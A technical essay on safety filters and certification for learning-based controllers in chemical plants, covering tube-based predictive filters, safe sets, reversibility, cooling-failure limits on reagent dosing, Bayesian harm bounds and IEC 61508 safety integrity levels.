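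Real plants never match their models exactly. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extends the method to linear systems with bounded disturbances. The filter plans a path for an undisturbed plant, and a second controller steers the real plant back towards that path. If the disturbances stay within their bounds, the plant stays within a fixed distance of the path, in a region called a tube. The filter tightens the limits by that distance. If the tube extends 2 °C either side of the path and the limit is 80 °C, the planned temperature must stay at or below 78 °C. This margin is a kind of backoff, but it is calculated from the disturbance bounds rather than from a count of violations.

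If the filter in that paper finds no new plan at some step, it continues with the last plan it found, including the corrections for disturbances. By the time that plan runs out, the plant is in the end set, where another controller is known to keep it safe.

If the model is learned from data, the guarantee is probabilistic. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use a model with uncertain parameters and require that, with at least a stated probability, the plant stays within all its limits at all times. Because the uncertainty is about the plant itself, a 99% guarantee allows up to a 1% chance that the filter fails, and it may then fail many times in a row.

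A basic version of this filter forbids any plan that enters states where the engineers do not trust the model. If the data covered only 30 to 40 °C, it would have forbidden any plan that let the Huddersfield vessel cool to 25 °C. The full version allows the plant to enter these states with wider margins.

### Tests on simulated reactors and tanks

In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) calculated the largest safe set for a simulated continuous-flow reactor. The controller set the coolant temperature and had to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K. If the concentration of the reactant was too high or too low, no permitted coolant temperature could keep the reactor within these limits, whatever its current temperature.

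The safe set was first used in training, where every run started inside it and the policy was penalized for leaving it. Policies trained this way left the set in an average of 8.42% of 10,000 test runs, compared with 34.30% for policies trained with only the ordinary limits. The rate varied widely among the 20 policies trained with the safe set, from 0.02% to 13.90%.

They then added a filter. If the predicted next state was outside the safe set, the program briefly retrained the policy on that state, and if this did not help, it took a safe action from a stored table. With this filter, the reactor stayed in the safe set in all 10,000 runs. It also stayed there when the concentration and temperature of the incoming material varied, because the filter checked each action against the worst variation within specified bounds. When the filter ignored these variations, the reactor left the safe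 set in 28 of the 10,000 runs.

The test variations came from the same range the filter assumed. The perfect result therefore shows that the calculation works, but not that the range would be right for a real reactor. The reactor model also had only two state variables, which made it possible to calculate the safe set.

Some methods correct actions without being safety filters in this sense. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a simulated polymerization reactor using only recorded data. They also trained a neural network to predict the cost of each action, and shifted every proposed action in the direction that lowered the predicted cost. In any given state, the network's predicted cost has a single valley as the action varies, by design, which makes the correction's direction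 more reliable.

Scores ranged from 0 for the worst run in the recorded data to 100 for the best. The correction raised the average score from 39.5 to 71.3 for a controller that simply imitated the data, but only from 92.0 to 92.3 for a stronger controller. When the stronger controller started up the reactor, the correction slightly lowered the average score but raised the worst score from 72.7 to 81.1.

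The method improves control but does not certify that any action is safe. The "cost" in this study is the distance from the temperature and concentration setpoints, so a reactor 5 K too cold has the same cost as one 5 K too hot, although only overheating leads towards a runaway. The correction also made the imitating controller overshoot its targets early in some runs.

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a filter that can be certified. It solves the same kind of optimization problem as a predictive filter, but the numbers in its constraints are learned through reinforcement learning. After training, engineers can search for the worst next state that could follow from any state in the safe set and any action the controller might propose. The filter is certified if that worst next state is also in the safe set. The exact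 search is hard, so Yin and colleagues propose an approximation that may fail to certify a safe filter but does not certify an unsafe one.

The filter was tested on three simulated systems by adding noise to the controller's proposed actions. The table shows the share of steps with a violation when the controller had to hold a fixed setpoint at the highest noise level.

| System | No filter | Conventional predictive filter | Ordinary learned filter | Yin and colleagues' filter |
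|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a simple motion model) | 81% | no solution | 18% | 0% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 85% | no solution | 10% | 0% |
| Four connected tanks | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The conventional filter's failures in the table are evidence against that particular version, not against predictive filters in general. By the argument above, a predictive filter that starts with a plan should always have another one, however bad the controller's proposals are. If it runs out of plans, the model, the end set, the starting state or the solver did not meet the conditions. On the connected tanks, the system most like a process plant, the conventional filter was just as safe and changed the proposed actions less.

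The new filter needed about 120 times fewer calculations per step on the tanks, but its certificate applies only to linear systems. Finding the worst case for the certificate requires a model of the plant, even though the filter itself does not need one. The certificate also assumes that the filter solves its optimization problem exactly, whereas the fast version stops after a fixed number of rounds. Yin and colleagues leave uncertainty about the plant to future work.

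### The effect of filtering on performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce a controller's long-run performance, even though it overrides some of the controller's actions. They consider an ideal filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the plant out of the largest safe set. A controller trained with this filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe controller, provided it keeps running with the filter.

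The ideal filter outputs only safe actions and leaves safe actions unchanged, so learning with it is equivalent to choosing among exactly the safe actions. When the tank's level is 8.7 meters, proposed inflows of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 all have the same effect, because the filter reduces the last two to 0.5.

The proof assumes that every training run starts in the largest safe set, that the plant's behavior and the rewards do not change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the learning algorithm would converge without a filter. Engineers often have only a smaller safe set, and a filter based on it will block some safe actions, perhaps including the best ones. In tests on simulated robots, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the trained controllers performed as well as or better than those trained without a filter.

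Training with the filter can also prevent a problem reported in earlier studies, in which a controller that did not account for the filter kept proposing unsafe actions and made the system oscillate. But this training makes the controller dependent on the filter. The tank's controller, for example, need not learn that an inflow of 1.0 is dangerous at 8.7 meters. If someone later switched off the filter, the level could rise to 9.5 meters in one step.

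### Turning a violation budget into a limit for each action

A filter can also enforce a budget for the total cost of a run. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a limit for each action by dividing the remaining budget among the remaining steps:

limit = g × (budget − cost so far) / steps left

The factor g is at most 1. In the paper's driving tests, it falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly.

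For example, a budget of 10 for 100 steps gives an initial limit of 0.1 per step when g is 1. If the first 40 steps use only 1 of the 10, the limit rises to 9/60, or 0.15. In heavy traffic, with g = 0.5, the limit would instead be 0.075. If a proposed action would use more of the budget than the limit allows, the filter replaces it with a fallback action.

No action can use more than its share of the remaining budget, so every run stays within the budget, not just the average over runs. This assumes that the filter correctly estimates how much of the budget each action uses and always has a fallback action within the limit.

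Across four simulated driving tasks, the method reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, but in merging traffic with the strongest changes, the rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. According to the paper, the individual figures may be imprecise because the number of training runs was limited.

The paper does not analyze the remaining collisions, but they are compatible with its guarantee. The guarantee limits a cost based on the distance to other vehicles, and a car within that limit can still crash a moment later if another driver does something unexpected. The filter's fallback is the least risky of a few available actions, and sometimes none of them may be safe. It does not look for a backup plan several steps ahead.

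The study did not test the method on an industrial plant, where a positive budget would still allow some violation.

### How filters fail, and what can help

Wrong bounds on disturbances can make a filter certify a dangerous action, as with the blocked outlet. Engineers can widen the bounds to include such faults. If the tank's filter allowed for an outflow of zero, the highest certified inflow at 9 meters would fall from 0.2 to zero, which is a minor restriction. But wider bounds cannot keep the tank safe under every fault. If a burst pipe drained 1.2 meters per step, a nearly empty tank would fall below 1 meter even at full inflow.

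An unexpected disturbance can also leave a predictive filter without any plan that meets the limits. In the recovery method from Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 paper, the filter first calculates the smallest total violation any plan can achieve, then picks the action closest to the controller's proposal that requires no more violation than that. Relaxing the limits does not by itself ensure that the plant returns to safety, so the method also tightens the limits at later steps of the plan and places a barrier function at its end. If the model's assumptions hold again after the disturbance, the plant moves back towards the states where the ordinary filter works, but the equipment has to withstand the violation in the meantime.

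A sensor fault can cause a filter to allow unsafe actions even if its model is perfect. If the tank is at 9.0 meters but the gauge shows 8.6, the filter allows an inflow of 0.6 and the level may reach 9.4 meters. If the engineers know the gauge is accurate to within 0.1 meters, the filter can add 0.1 to every reading when it checks the upper limit. This does not help if the gauge is stuck at 5 meters, because the filter will allow full inflow until the tank overflows. A second gauge, or a comparison with the measured flows, can reveal the fault.

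Some important quantities have no sensor. In Durkin and colleagues' simulated reactor, for example, the controller had no measurements of the concentrations of the initiator, which starts the reaction, or of the reactive molecules it produces. A filter for such a reactor has to estimate these concentrations and allow for errors in the estimates. The same applies to unreacted reagent in a semi-batch reactor if the plant cannot measure it directly.

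When control actions take effect after a delay, earlier actions partly determine what happens next. Suppose water takes one step to travel from the valve to the tank. If the level is 8.7 meters and an inflow of 0.8 is already in the pipe, the level may reach 9.3 meters regardless of the controller's next action. Engineers can address this by including the water in the pipe in the state, so that the filter intervenes a step earlier. They also need to know the longest possible delay.

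Computing time can add to the delay. Bo and colleagues' check took 0.20 seconds on average, well within the six seconds between actions. When the filter had to retrain the policy, each attempt took about two seconds, so there was time for only two attempts. A predictive filter for a large nonlinear plant may take much longer. It can save time by simulating a fixed backup policy or by doing part of the calculation while the controller is still choosing its action. If it does not finish in time, it can carry out the next step of the previous plan, which remains valid as long as the model and the disturbance bounds hold.

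Caution can also reduce profit. In Bo and colleagues' reactor, the most profitable steady state was at 354.98 K, just below the 355 K limit, but the trained controllers settled far from it. Few operators would run a real reactor that close to its limit, but a filter can also block actions that are safe by a comfortable margin. To make a filter less cautious, engineers can use better data to justify tighter disturbance bounds. They can also start with a small safe set and expand it as the filter certifies more states, as Wabersich and Zeilinger propose for linear systems.

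The hardest failure to repair is the lack of a safe fallback action. If the slow-valve tank is already at 8.7 meters with an inflow of 1.0 when the filter is switched on, the filter cannot guarantee that the level will stay below 9 meters. It has to be running while the tank is still in the safe set, and block actions that would lead out of it. No backup plan can remove a dose of reagent from the vessel, so the filter must establish before the dose that the cooling can handle the heat still to be released.

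## Deciding whether to take an action that cannot be undone

Feedback corrects most of a controller's mistakes, so engineers can accept a rule that is often slightly wrong if the corrections arrive in time. But feedback cannot correct a dose of reagent that was too large. By the time the thermometer shows the effect, the excess is already reacting, and the reading can improve only later doses. The evidence that a dose is safe therefore has to be complete before the feed valve opens.

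### Keeping a way back

Making that case mostly means showing that the plant can still reach a safe state afterwards. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turned this idea into a formal requirement. Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that a program can get from any state to any other and so can eventually make up for every mistake. Most physical systems lack this property. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again.

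The requirement starts from a home state, such as the helicopter standing on the ground. Someone may end the flight at an unpredictable time. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P[the return policy reaches home from wherever the system then is] ≥ δ

Here a higher δ is safer. The probability covers both random events and uncertainty about how the system behaves.

For a semi-batch reactor, the home state could be a vessel in which all the reagent has reacted. The controller cannot take back a dose, but it may still be able to reach this safe state by closing the feed valve, keeping the cooling on and waiting. Whether it can depends on how much reagent is in the vessel and whether the cooling keeps working.

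Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of safe actions, though simpler, does not work in general. In one of their examples, a safe plan and an unsafe plan start with the same action, and the danger depends on how often the program later visits a risky state. A safe set avoids this problem because steps within it carry no risk as long as the disturbances stay within their bounds.

Operators also need to know which way back will work. Suppose a reactor has two emergency drains, one of which is blocked, and there is time to try only one. Although one drain works, operators who don't know which have only a 50% chance of emptying the vessel.

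Averaging the possible models can also hide the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a valve is permanently stuck. An averaged model treats each attempt to open it as an independent 50% chance, so at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. In reality, the chance that the valve ever opens is 50%, however many times the controller tries.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They start with the averaged model and subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. Every policy that meets the condition is δ-safe, but the condition rejects some safe policies. In simulations, including one of Martian terrain, their method explored better than methods that ignored safety.

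### States with no way back

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, define the states that such a policy has to avoid. A state is *irrecoverable* if no violation has happened yet but one will, whatever the controller does, as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop. It is *k*-irrecoverable if the violation is certain to happen within *k* steps.

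They also propose a way to learn which states these are. The program earns a reward of 1 for every step without a violation, and the run ends at the first violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the program can stay safe forever has a value of 100. If a violation is unavoidable after *k* safe steps, the value is only

(1 − 0.99ᵏ) / (1 − 0.99)

or about 9.6 for *k* = 10. A threshold between the two values separates safe states from irrecoverable ones. The experiments, on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, used a threshold of 50.

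That threshold would be too low for slow accidents. A state that leads to a violation after 120 steps has a value of about 70, so it would count as safe. For a controller that acts every 30 seconds, 120 steps is an hour, roughly the time the Huddersfield vessel took to overheat. The theory therefore requires an upper bound on the delay and a threshold set to match that bound, but the engineers have to know the bound.

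The experiments also show that a network can control a system well without yielding a reliable safety function. Two of the trained networks scored 493 and 500 out of 500 at balancing the pole, but the safety functions derived from them met the required conditions in only 48% and 75% of the states tested.

### Learning which actions can be undone

A program can also try to learn directly whether each action is reversible. In Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal's *Learning to Undo* (2025), the program checks whether the system returns to its earlier state within a fixed number of steps after an action. A running average of the results, Φ, is near 1 for actions the program can usually undo and near 0 for those it cannot. Training subtracts a penalty proportional to 1 − Φ from the reward.

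The full method also has a *rollback*, in which the program returns the system to its previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected. The tests used two small grid games. In one, a walker has to avoid a cliff on a 4-by-12 grid. In the other, a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid. The table shows the average number of failures per run.

| Method | Falls from the cliff | Illegal taxi pick-ups and drop-offs |
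|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.209 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Full method | 0.004 | 0.07 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the rollback. The reversibility penalty alone did slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning. Rollback works in a grid game because the program can reset the game, which is not possible with a reactor after a bad dose.

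Another drawback is that Φ falls only after the system has failed to return, so the program can detect an irreversible action only by taking it. For a reactor, engineers need a way to judge whether the dose can be undone before adding it.

### If the cooling fails now

Chemical engineers already have one. *Safety lecture* (2020), a set of slides on reactor hazards, gives the standard formula for the temperature a reactor can reach if its cooling fails:

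highest temperature = T + a × ΔT

T is the current temperature, and a is the unreacted reagent in the vessel as a fraction of the full charge. ΔT is the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the temperature would rise if the full charge reacted and no heat escaped. A large vessel without cooling loses almost no heat, because its surface area is small relative to its volume. Industria Química, a trade magazine, compares such a vessel to a perfectly insulated flask.

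Suppose the reactor is at 80 °C, ΔT is 100 K, and the contents must stay below 120 °C because a second reaction starts there. The permitted unreacted fraction is

(120 − 80) / 100 = 40%

If ΔT could be 10% higher than the laboratory measured, the limit falls to 40/110, or 36.4%. If the estimate of a may also be wrong by 3 percentage points, the controller has to stop when the estimate reaches about 33%.

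With 600 equal doses, each dose adds about 0.17 percentage points. If the estimate of unreacted reagent is 33.0%, the controller may add the next dose. If it is 33.3%, the controller has to wait until some of the reagent has reacted. Because the estimate includes what is left of all the earlier doses, many small doses cannot add up to a large excess.

Few plants can measure *a* directly, but they can estimate it from the heat removed so far. For example, if 90% of the reagent has gone in and the heat shows that 60% has reacted, *a* is 30%. An error of 5% in the measured heat would change *a* by 3 percentage points. The limit on *a* also depends on how much material is in the vessel. If the vessel holds only 80% of its final contents, the same amount of unreacted reagent has less material to heat, so the 40% limit falls to 32%.

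The calculation assumes that the cooling fails, so nobody has to estimate how likely that is. The result is the same whether the pump fails once a year or once a century.

This decision depends on measured chemistry. *Synthesis of 4-chloro-3-nitrobenzotrifluoride*, a study of one hazardous process, lists what engineers need to know, including the heat of reaction, the heat capacity, the temperatures at which dangerous decomposition can start, and the effects of impurities and operating errors. According to *Investigation into Maximum Temperature of Synthesis Reaction and Accumulation*, the largest accumulation of unreacted material depends on the reaction's kinetics and the operating conditions, so a figure measured at 35 °C may be wrong for a vessel at 25 °C.

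Designers have long used the test to plan feeds. *Optimization of a Semi-Batch Reaction System under Safety Constraints* looks for the feed rate that gives the highest yield while leaving the reactor able to withstand a cooling failure. In *Optimal Control of Batch Processes via a Deterministic Q-Learning Method*, ElMezain, Saleh and colleagues (2019) applied the same constraint to a learned controller. Their simulated reactor ran at a constant temperature, so the constraint became a limit of 0.63 moles per liter on the concentration of unreacted reagent. The controller needed 19.8 hours to make the required product, and its solution matched one already known from conventional optimization.

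This shows that a learned controller can work within the limit. But ElMezain and colleagues tested this reactor only with a failed feed pump, and they report no test in which the real chemistry differed from the assumed chemistry.

Differences between a controller's model and the real process can lead to a shutdown. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, simulated a polymerization reactor that normally runs at about 78 °C. They made the heat of reaction 20% higher, and the heat transfer to the cooling system 20% lower, than a predictive controller assumed. In five of the ten batches, the reaction also sped up in a way that the controller's model left out. All ten batches reached the shutdown temperature of 100 °C. A version of the controller that updated its model from temperature and pressure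 readings kept all ten within their limits.

The cooling was working in those simulations. The cooling-failure calculation assumes no heat transfer, so an error in heat transfer would not affect it, but the error in the heat of reaction would. If ΔT were 120 K instead of 100 K, the permitted fraction would fall from 40% to 33%, before allowing for errors in a.

### When several theories fit the data

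Sometimes the engineers are unsure both which reactions will take place and how much heat they will release. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a rule for such cases in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The paper is about AI systems in general, but its mathematics also applies to a reactor. In the paper, a *theory* is a complete account of how the system behaves. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which is its probability before any data, and the data then raise or lower that probability.

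Suppose a reactor is unusually cold, and the engineers consider three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm from the next dose |
|---|---|---|
| The reagent reacts promptly | 90% | 0.1% |
| The reagent accumulates | 8% | 20% |
| The reagent accumulates, and a second reaction will follow | 2% | 90% |

The probability-weighted average chance of harm is about 3.5%, so a rule that refuses actions when this average exceeds 5% would allow the dose. The paper's rule instead takes the highest chance of harm under any theory that is still plausible, and refuses the action if that exceeds the threshold.

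The rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 5%, the rule keeps accumulation, because 8/98 is about 8%, but drops the second reaction, which is at 2%. The highest chance of harm under the remaining theories is 20%, so the rule blocks the dose. With α = 1%, it keeps all three theories, and the highest chance of harm is 90%. With α = 10%, it keeps only the first theory, under which the chance of harm is 0.1%, so it allows the dose.

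Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of harm under the true theory ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every step, provided that

α < δ × prior weight of the true theory

The proof relies on a limit to how misleading the data can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. When this bound holds and α is smaller than it, the rule never discards the true theory.

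The condition on α is hard to use because it depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. If δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005 when that weight is 1%, and below 0.00000005 when it is one in a million. With an α that small, the rule may have to keep so many far-fetched theories that it blocks almost every action. If the true theory was not among those considered, its weight is zero and there is no guarantee.

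An experiment in the same paper shows the effect of α. A program repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average payoffs, and a payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The 1,024 theories of the payoffs had equal prior weight, so a guarantee with 95% confidence would need α below about 0.00005.

With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a rule based on the average chance of harm, and was sometimes worse on both reward and explosions.

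The rule's estimate of the chance of harm was at or above the true chance more often than the theory guaranteed, mostly because the rule overestimated it for the less dangerous actions. When α was large, the rule usually underestimated the chance of harm for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. An engineer who checked only how often the bound held overall would have missed these underestimates.

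### One action and a whole deployment

Even a program given the true theory had many explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm, because the risks added up over as many as 25 actions per run.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate limits on the risk of harm from an AI system that predicts the consequences of actions but has no stake in the outcome. The first applies to each answer: a guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm by at least a threshold amount, compared with withholding it. The second limits the extra risk from the whole deployment, compared with never answering.

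Both limits use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. When p is small, adding x to the log-odds multiplies p by about eˣ. Suppose the probability of harm is one in a million if the system releases nothing, and each release adds 0.01 to the log-odds, which raises the probability by about 1%. If the increases add up over 600 releases, the total is 6, and the probability of harm rises to about 400 in a million. For the probability to no more than double over those 600 releases, each release could add only about 0.0012.

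This division works only if the increases add up, which the paper does not assume. It treats the limit on the whole deployment as a separate condition that the designers have to check or assume, and leaves methods for dividing the risk to future work.

The cooling-failure test for a reactor accounts for earlier doses through the unreacted fraction, but not for the chance that the chemistry data are wrong. Such an error would affect every dose in every batch, so a plant owner needs a limit on that risk for the whole period in which the controller will use the data.

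### Is every guarantee a probability in disguise?

A critic could say that this concedes the main point. The cooling-failure test appears to give a definite answer, but ΔT might be wrong, and so might the estimate of a. The dose is then safe only with some probability, just as it is under a chance constraint. If harm is impossible when all the assumptions hold, then

P[harm] ≤ P[at least one assumption is false]

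and the right-hand side is never zero.

The usual reply is that these assumptions concern this vessel at this moment, so people can check them before the dose. A chemist can measure ΔT with a calorimeter, and an operator can confirm that the stirrer is turning and compare the heat removed with the amount of reagent fed. If a check fails, the operator withholds the dose. No inspection of the vessel can show whether this batch will be among the 1% that a chance constraint allows to fail.

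The reply is convincing for errors that someone has thought to look for, but weaker for the rest. The formula has no term for a leaking steam valve, which may have been a source of the extra heat at Huddersfield, so a dose there could have passed the test despite a leak, even with every listed assumption confirmed. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes that software agents certify irreversible actions, such as sending a message, before carrying them out. Its risk bound includes a separate term for the chance that the true situation was never considered.

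The reply also works less well for the Bayesian bound, because inspecting a reactor cannot show whether the true theory had enough prior weight. The bound is explicitly a probability. Its advantage is that it uses data about the present state instead of an average over all batches.

A per-action guarantee gives the engineer information that a violation rate does not, although the critic is right that it does not make harm impossible. A controller with an excellent record over ordinary batches can fail the cooling-failure test in a cold vessel, and the engineer will know about the failed test before the dose goes in.

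### Waiting, measuring and smaller doses

If an action fails the test, the controller can often wait, which reduces production but lets it decide later. Suppose the estimated unreacted fraction is 35%, the limit is 33%, and half the unreacted reagent reacts every 20 minutes. The estimate then falls to the limit in less than two minutes. In a vessel so cold that half the reagent takes 20 hours to react, the same drop takes about 1.7 hours.

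Waiting is more useful if someone gathers information in the meantime. In the worked example, removing the uncertainty in ΔT would raise the limit on the estimate from about 33% to 37%, while removing the uncertainty in *a* instead would raise it to about 36%. The owner can compare these gains with the cost of each measurement.

The measurement itself must be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that a program must be able to learn about an action before trying it, which is possible only if evidence from one situation helps predict what will happen in another. For example, a calorimeter test on a small sample at 25 °C can measure how quickly the reagent reacts at that temperature without putting a full vessel at risk.

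A smaller dose can also serve as a test. If 1% of the reagent is added and the expected heat appears within a few minutes, the reaction is keeping up with the additions. If no heat appears, the reagent may be accumulating, and the controller should not treat the steady temperature as a sign that it is safe to continue. Small doses reduce the risk only if the controller waits for the result of each one, because ten doses of 1% in quick succession are about as dangerous as one dose of 10%.

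The conventional controller that Zhou and Matias designed increases the feed when the reactor needs less cooling than is available and reduces it when the reactor needs more. It kept all 20 simulated batches in their main tests within the limits. But in a cold or badly stirred vessel, low demand for cooling can mean that unreacted reagent is accumulating, and a rule like this would add more. Such a vessel needs a separate limit on the unreacted fraction.

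Another option is to ask an operator to approve the action. The operator may know things that the model leaves out, such as recent work on a steam valve. Nobody can think carefully about 600 doses in five hours, so it makes more sense to require approval at a few important points, such as the start of the feed and any restart after an interruption. Approval adds little if the operator sees only the controller's own estimate, so the operator also needs to see the temperature, the estimated unreacted fraction and the result of the cooling-failure calculation. People decided to resume dosing at Huddersfield, so human approval does not guarantee safety either.

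### When waiting is dangerous

Refusing an action is safe only if the plant stays safe without it. For the guardrail in their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. They note that cases where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis, and that a system that takes actions needs a cautious default.

Even stopping the feed to a reactor can raise its temperature at first. Suppose the reaction produces 100 kilowatts of heat, the jacket removes its maximum of 85, and the cold feed absorbs the other 15. If the controller closes the feed valve, that 15 kilowatts of cooling disappears at once, while the reagent already in the vessel continues to react. The temperature rises until the reaction slows down. Stopping the feed may still be right, but the controller has to do it while the reactor is still cool enough to withstand that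 rise.

Changes in the process during a pause also matter. The pause at Huddersfield left the vessel too cold for the next doses to react promptly. According to *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2021), a bulletin about the accident, the available cooling could not control the temperature once the feed was complete.

Waiting is most dangerous when the safe response is irreversible. Suppose a reactor is at 100 °C and heating by 2 °C per minute. The operators can dump its contents into a quench tank, but this takes four minutes and destroys the batch. If the heating rate stayed constant, the reactor would reach its 120 °C limit in ten minutes, leaving six minutes to decide. But reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the heating rate doubles with every 10 °C, the reactor reaches the limit in about 5.4 minutes, leaving less than a minute and a half to decide.

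Requiring human approval for every irreversible action would probably delay the dump until it was too late. The engineers have to run the same calculation for doing nothing as for acting, and set in advance the conditions under which the dump starts without approval.

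## Independent protection systems and safety standards

Chemical plants have safeguards that work independently of the controller, because even conventional control can fail when engineers mistune loops, valves stick or sensors drift. The same safeguards also protect against a learned controller's violations, which makes a limit on the average number of violations more useful than it would be without them. If an independent system catches nearly every violation before it does harm, the owner mainly needs to know how often that system will have to act.

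### What protects a plant when its controller errs

Suppose a reactor normally runs at 80 °C and must stay below 120 °C, where a dangerous second reaction starts. Several protection layers can act between these two temperatures.

At 90 °C an alarm sounds, and an operator can cut the feed or look for the cause. This works only if the operator has time to respond and takes the alarm seriously. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that false alarms from AI systems can distract operators and lead to further errors. It adds that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand.

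An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, it might keep the feed valve closed whenever the stirrer has stopped or the vessel is below 30 °C. That rule would have blocked the dose given at 25 °C at Huddersfield. Like a safety filter, an interlock checks actions in advance, but it uses a few direct measurements instead of a model's predictions.

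The safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down at 100 °C by closing the feed valve and turning the cooling up to maximum. It consists of sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with preset limits, and valves or switches that act on the result. It must bring the reactor to a safe state within the process safety time, which is the time available before the accident can happen.

If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve opens or a thin metal disc bursts, and the contents escape, ideally into a catch tank. These devices need no software. They can keep the vessel from bursting if the opening is large enough for the flow, but they do not stop the reaction.

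### Why the layers must be independent

A protection layer is useful only if it still works after the controller fails. Suppose the controller and the shutdown system read the same thermometer, and it sticks at 75 °C. The controller keeps feeding the reactor because the reading is slightly low, and the shutdown system does nothing because the reading is below its limit. The safety instrumented system therefore has its own sensors, logic and valves, and the controller must not be able to change the safety system's limits.

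By this standard, a safety filter is usually part of the controller. It may run on the same computer, read the same sensors and use a model fitted to the same data. Its proof can be correct and it can greatly reduce violations, but the plant still needs a shutdown system that does not share those parts.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in every industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both assign each safety function, such as "close the feed valve at 100 °C", a safety integrity level (SIL), with level 4 being the most reliable.

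| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that have to act at most once a year, and the hourly rate of dangerous failures applies to those that act more often or run continuously. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the function from protecting the plant. A fault that shuts the reactor down for no reason interrupts production but is not a dangerous failure.

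To choose a level, engineers compare the expected number of demands with the number of accidents the owner will accept. Suppose the owner accepts one burst vessel in 10,000 years, and something in the plant demands a shutdown once every two years. The function may then fail in at most

0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

of demands, or 1 in 5,000, which requires SIL 3. If a better controller reduced the demands to one every 20 years, the function could fail in 1 demand in 500, and SIL 2 would be enough.

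### Random failures and design errors

Valves corrode and relays burn out at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of many similar parts. They can also install backups. If one shut-off valve fails to close in 1 demand in 100, two valves in series will both fail in 1 demand in 10,000, provided they fail independently.

Unlike wear, a design error causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur. If a programmer enters a shutdown limit of 200 °C instead of 100 °C, the shutdown system won't trigger a shutdown at 100 °C, and neither will a second computer running the same program. Data on worn parts cannot be used to estimate the probability of such a mistake. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how to develop the system, in a life cycle of 16 phases from hazard analysis through design to operation and maintenance. For software, this includes testing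 each function and the branches of the program, with stricter tests at higher safety integrity levels. A safety function has to meet these requirements as well as the failure rates in the table.

A learned policy's mistakes are design errors in this sense, because a fixed policy without built-in randomness makes the same wrong choice every time it encounters the same state. A rate of 3.5 violations a year reflects how often the plant enters states that the policy handles badly, so a new raw material or a different product could suddenly change the rate.

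The usual software tests also work poorly for neural networks. A network performs almost the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run every line of its code yet reveal very little about what it does in other states.

For these reasons, it is much easier to keep the learned controller outside the safety system than to certify it as part of one. A controller outside the safety system needs no safety integrity level, but its owner cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 a year, which is where the weakest level in the table starts. An owner who relies on a lower rate is in effect treating the controller as a safety function and would have to develop it as one.

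### When an average guarantee is enough

Take the earlier example of a controller that is 99.99% reliable per decision and causes about 3.5 violations a year. On its own that would be an alarming record for a reactor. Now suppose that every violation triggers a shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands. The expected number of hazardous events is

3.5 × 0.001 = 0.0035 a year

or about one every 286 years.

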